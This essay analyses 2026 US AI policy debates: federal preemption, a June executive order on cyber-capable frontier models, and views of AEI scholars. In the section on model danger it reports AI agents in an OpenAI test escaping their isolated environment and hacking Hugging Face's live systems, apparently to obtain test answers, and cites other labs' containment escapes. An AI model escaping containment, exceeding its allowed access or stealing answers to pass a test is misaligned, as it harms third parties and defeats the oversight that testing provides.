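The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states set a higher minimum. Congress set something close to a ceiling in 2003 with its junk email law, which displaced a stricter California law before that law took effect. California itself set a ceiling in SB 53, which bars the state's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

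A federal floor does little to reduce the patchwork, because every stricter state rule survives. That is why Londono (2026) wants a ceiling, insisting in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework can help consumers and industry only if it is a "unifying, preemptive statute". A moratorium would also make the rules uniform, but by leaving frontier developers with no AI-specific duties. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* classes the 2025 version as express preemption, which is legally correct and helps explain why people confuse a moratorium with a ceiling. LawAI notes that more and more politicians have since rejected replacing state rules with nothing. The R Street Institute itself has suggested that Congress consider model safety, transparency and chatbots as part of a national framework.

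Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, opposes both. But the risks depend on what the federal law contains. If Congress adopted New York's 72-hour deadline and Illinois's audit requirement nationwide and barred states from passing anything stricter, the public would lose little protection at first, and most states would gain some. If a new kind of harm appeared later, though, states would have to wait for Congress to act. Letting the bar on stricter state laws expire after a few years would reduce that danger.

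The White House's request that Congress preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" is hard to place in the table. Just Security, a law and policy site, objects that the phrase has no established meaning in preemption law. A developer could not tell from it whether New York's deadline survived, and courts in different parts of the country might disagree for years, leaving companies with conflicting rulings as well as the patchwork of state laws.

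Tews did not choose among these options in the Forcepoint interview. Her remark that AI needs no brand new laws is closest to a moratorium that leaves general state law alone. The voluntary guidance she prefers would leave state law in force, so the developer would still have to report to New York within 72 hours.

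## Does light-touch regulation suit the most capable models, and do AEI scholars agree?

Light-touch regulation only partly suits the most capable models. Voluntary cooperation can get software flaws fixed quickly once AI has found them, but developers can decline to take part, and such cooperation does little about accidents during their own tests. AEI scholars disagree about how much the government should do. One wants no AI regulation, another wants a stronger federal testing centre, and Tews wants industry to lead.

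### The June 2026 executive order

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a small set of technology, finance and security organizations instead of releasing it to the public, so that they could patch their systems first. *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready* (Bailey, 2026), an article for AEI, cites Mozilla's report that its Firefox team fixed more security bugs that month with Mythos than in the previous 15 months combined. An attacker with the same model could have exploited those bugs.

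The White House had trouble deciding what to do. In early May Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said that future models should reach the public only after they had been "proven safe. Just like an FDA drug." By that evening the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had backed away from the idea. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. He signed a new version on 2 June.

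Accounts differ on how much the order changed between the May draft and the signed version. BGR calls the signed order scaled back, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the draft as nearly identical. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar who discussed the order with Tews, said that the White House cut the draft's voluntary testing period from 90 days to 30. The signed order doesn't mention the 90-day figure.

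*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, provides that a developer may give the government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order sets no timetable for public release, so it also differs from the common description of 30 days of testing before public release. Frazier noted that the order does not specify calendar or business days, and 30 business days would take at least six weeks.

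The scheme applies only to a "covered frontier model", one whose hacking abilities exceed a set threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking service, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The tests are classified, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold makes sense. Frazier asked why the job had not gone to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing centre within NIST.

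Much of the order is about defence. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 30 days to issue binding directives on protecting civilian federal systems. It also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Hospitals can ignore this help, because the directives bind only federal agencies. The Treasury had to set up a voluntary clearinghouse to find flaws and coordinate patches. Frazier doubted that CISA had enough staff to do its part, since its workforce had shrunk and its new director was rehiring far too slowly.

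The order is light-touch in most respects. Trump told prosecutors to prioritize existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud when criminals use AI to break into systems. He also specified that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licence. That clause does not bind Congress or limit the government's other powers.

### What Tews thinks of voluntary testing

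Tews gave her own view on 28 May, after Trump had rejected the first draft and before he signed the second. Tews (2026), in *AI Cybersecurity Can’t Wait for Washington: Why Industry Must Lead*, compared two events from that month. CAISI had announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before deployment. Anthropic had changed Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Mythos, so that partners could pass on what they learned about AI threats. She found Anthropic's change more instructive.

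She also wrote that Trump's decision to halt the order showed the government was taking AI oversight seriously. That is a generous reading if, as Frazier heard, Sacks had warned the president that testing could set the country back against China.

Glasswing is a good example for her side, since Anthropic could rewrite the terms without waiting for a rulemaking. But Anthropic also chose the partners, and another developer could release a similar model with no such programme. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes the opposing case in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, written for Brookings. He wants to ensure that AI labs make decisions with the public interest in mind.

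Tews's conversation with Frazier aired in June, and AEI published an abridged transcript on 9 July. In her introduction to *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?*, Tews (2026) wrote that Washington "may be struggling to keep pace" and that the order is an attempt to narrow the gap. She listed several open questions, including whether a voluntary framework "could become coercive in practice", which she then asked Frazier about.

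Frazier replied that a future administration could praise the companies that took part and call out those that did not, with clear consequences for their business. In the transcript, Tews neither accepts nor rejects this answer. The transcript is abridged, though, and leaves out some of what she said, since at one point Frazier praises "that idea of an infinity loop" in education, which appears nowhere in the printed question. In AEI's description of the episode, *Frontier AI and the Cybersecurity Challenges (with Kevin Frazier)*, Julia Torres (2026) asks more pointedly whether the process is "really voluntary" if officials want to review every model before release. The signed order, however, covers only the models that the NSA designates.

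On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department separately required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and the related Fable 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (2026). Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer. The government reversed its decision 18 days later.

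The Commerce Department acted under export controls, not under the voluntary scheme, which officials had until 1 August to design. But the episode changes what "voluntary" means to a developer, because a company that declines to share a model now knows that the government can shut that model down under another law. Tews's conversation with Frazier aired four days after the directive, but the abridged transcript doesn't mention the directive.

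### How dangerous are the newest models?

In autumn 2025 Tews called fear-mongering about AI unnecessary because most of the technology had not been applied. By August 2026 she no longer treated the danger as hypothetical, at least in cybersecurity. Introducing her podcast episode *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity?* (Tews, 2026), she cited separate incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as proof that AI now discovers and exploits flaws "quicker than companies can patch them". The statement is her own rather than her guest's.

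Her guest, the policy consultant Evan Swarztrauber, described the OpenAI incident. The company was testing how well its models could hack and had deliberately loosened their safeguards. The models found a previously unknown flaw, escaped the isolated test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, the main hub for open-source AI, apparently to take the answers to the test. *Sovereign Agents*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, states that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in summer 2026 that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tasks.

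AI is outpacing society's usual means of securing digital systems, according to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026). The Academies, which advise the government on science, were judging the field as a whole, not one model. A company with an alert security team is better protected than most, but many small companies and hospitals have no such team.

### Could sector regulators respond?

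If a new model finds a flaw in software that banks, hospitals and water companies all use, someone must tell the company that makes the software, the company must write a patch, and every user must install it. A banking regulator can press banks to install the patch promptly, and health officials can press hospitals to do the same. But neither oversees the AI developer, and usually neither can make the software company write the patch.

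Sector-based regulation therefore works best at the last step, which matters because a patch protects nobody until people install it. That supports Howell's emphasis on the industries that use AI, where, in her words, the "genie is already out of the bottle". The earlier steps require work across sectors, which the order assigns to the NSA, CISA and the Treasury. This fits Tews's preference for using existing institutions, but the three agencies are not regulating one sector at a time.

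Supporters of light-touch rules can reply that holding back one model achieves little if attackers soon get another. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* predicts that malicious actors will soon have frontier models that can find unknown flaws. A CyberScoop opinion article, *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), makes a similar case against blocking models. The National Academies see better security across society as the remedy. Galvin (2026), in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, lists better software, faster responses and more sharing of threat information.

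Restrictions can also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the break-in with an American frontier model, the model's safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used a Chinese open-source model. Rules that made American models more restrictive could leave other victims in the same position.

This reply is persuasive against a long ban, but a short delay can be useful if defenders spend it patching. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos was such a delay, and it made Firefox safer. The disagreement is over who decides on the delay, since a developer whose rival is about to launch has a reason to cut it short.

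Better defence also requires an active government. The CyberScoop article itself says that only the government can build the long-term defence strategy the country needs, and CISA cannot help thousands of hospitals and utilities without enough staff. Even if Congress wrote few rules for AI, it might still have to spend heavily on security.

Neither a sector regulator nor the 30-day window would have helped Hugging Face much, because the break-in happened during an internal OpenAI test and the order's window is tied to a release. Preventing such accidents would require rules on how developers test their own models, or at least a strong expectation that they will pay for the damage.

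### Is technology-neutral law enough?

AEI's *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025) is an uncompromising defence of technology-neutral law. It appeared in July, a week after the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill. It concludes that neither Congress nor the states should regulate AI as such, because the law already forbids killing people "whether with a hammer, an automobile" or a machine that runs AI. The archived copy carries no byline, but the author writes in the first person, so the article is one scholar's opinion.

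The argument is strongest on definitions. Colorado's 2024 act defined an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The author challenges readers to exclude an ordinary light switch. A court could easily exclude the switch because it infers nothing, but would have more trouble with a spreadsheet that ranks job applicants. A broad definition makes companies pay lawyers to determine whether ordinary software counts as AI.

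This objection is weaker for frontier models. The June order does not depend on a general definition of AI, because the NSA tests what a model can do to a computer system. California and New York also avoid much of the problem by imposing their main duties only on very large developers. None of these measures would burden a company for using a ranking spreadsheet.

The author also predicts that rules like New York's will probably cause more deaths than they prevent, by delaying life-extending inventions, but gives no estimate. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is unlikely to delay a new drug.

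Technology-neutral law is harder to apply to the Hugging Face break-in. Federal computer-crime law mostly covers people who knowingly or intentionally enter a system without permission. Prosecutors could charge a criminal who told a model to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI told its models to take a test, and the models chose the target. Hugging Face might still sue for negligence, but a court would first have to decide how much care a developer owes to strangers when it tests a model. Congress could settle that question for AI companies alone, as the SAFE AI Act would, or for anyone who runs an autonomous system, which would keep the law technology-neutral.

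Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, object to the whole approach. They compare it to software built from hasty patches, where each new feature takes more work to add than the last. They argue that the government keeps applying laws written for other purposes and industries, and they want a new expert agency. The export directive against Anthropic supports their case. The law available to the Commerce Department covered foreign access, so the department ordered a cut-off by nationality, and American customers lost the models too. But the government also chose to act abruptly and then changed its mind, and an expert agency under the same president might have done the same.

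Like the July 2025 author, Tews says that AI needs no brand new laws, but she is less absolute because she would have legislators fix whatever existing laws miss. An accident caused by an AI agent seems to be such a gap, though she has not proposed a law for it.

### Other views at AEI

AEI takes no institutional positions, so its scholars speak for themselves. On frontier models they differ widely.

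John Bailey comes closest to a middle position. He rejects the comparison with the FDA because drugs are stable and well understood, while AI systems can behave differently in testing and in use. He wants a "light-touch coordination framework" in which developers tell the government early what their own evaluations show. But he wants CAISI to have more staff, expertise and legal authority, and he wants more pressure on developers to disclose risks, including those to mental health. He differs from Tews mostly in emphasis. In May, both wrote about CAISI's agreements. Bailey treated them as a late attempt to rebuild what Trump had discarded when he revoked Biden's AI order, while Tews found more to learn from Anthropic.

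Bailey also blames the administration for its own surprise. In March it had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its Claude model for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He argues that a developer can hardly keep the government informed while carrying that label. This is a problem for any voluntary scheme, because companies must trust the officials to whom they show their models.

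AEI scholars disagree more sharply about a slowdown. After the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, joined Elon Musk in calling for the industry to pace the frontier. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. He thinks the United States can do this and stay ahead, since it has about nine times China's computing power for AI, a more durable advantage than a research lead of a few months.

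Hal Brands, who writes on foreign policy for AEI, reached a similar conclusion in September in *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, but made it conditional on Washington seriously pursuing equal restraint from China. That would require diplomacy and a way to check compliance, which goes well beyond voluntary guidance for American companies.

In *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, Bronwyn Howell (2026) tells AI leaders to look for solutions themselves rather than pass the problem to politicians. Her advice is sound for steps a company can take alone, such as isolating its tests better. A slowdown is harder for the industry to arrange itself, because a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, and rivals that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law.

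James Pethokoukis is hostile to the strongest version of the idea, a permanent ban on "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) attributes calls for a ban to an aversion to risk and disruption across the political spectrum. That may explain some of the support, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. It is also unlikely to explain the views of Altman and Musk, who have made careers of disruption, though they asked for a slower pace and not a permanent ban.

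Tews does not appear to have taken a public position on a slowdown or a ban. Her belief that industry should lead puts her closest to Howell, and she has published nothing that supports the agreement with China that Brands wants. Her August introduction makes it harder for her to avoid taking a position. If AI already exploits flaws faster than companies can patch them, defenders need either quicker patches or more time, and so far she has written only about quicker patches.
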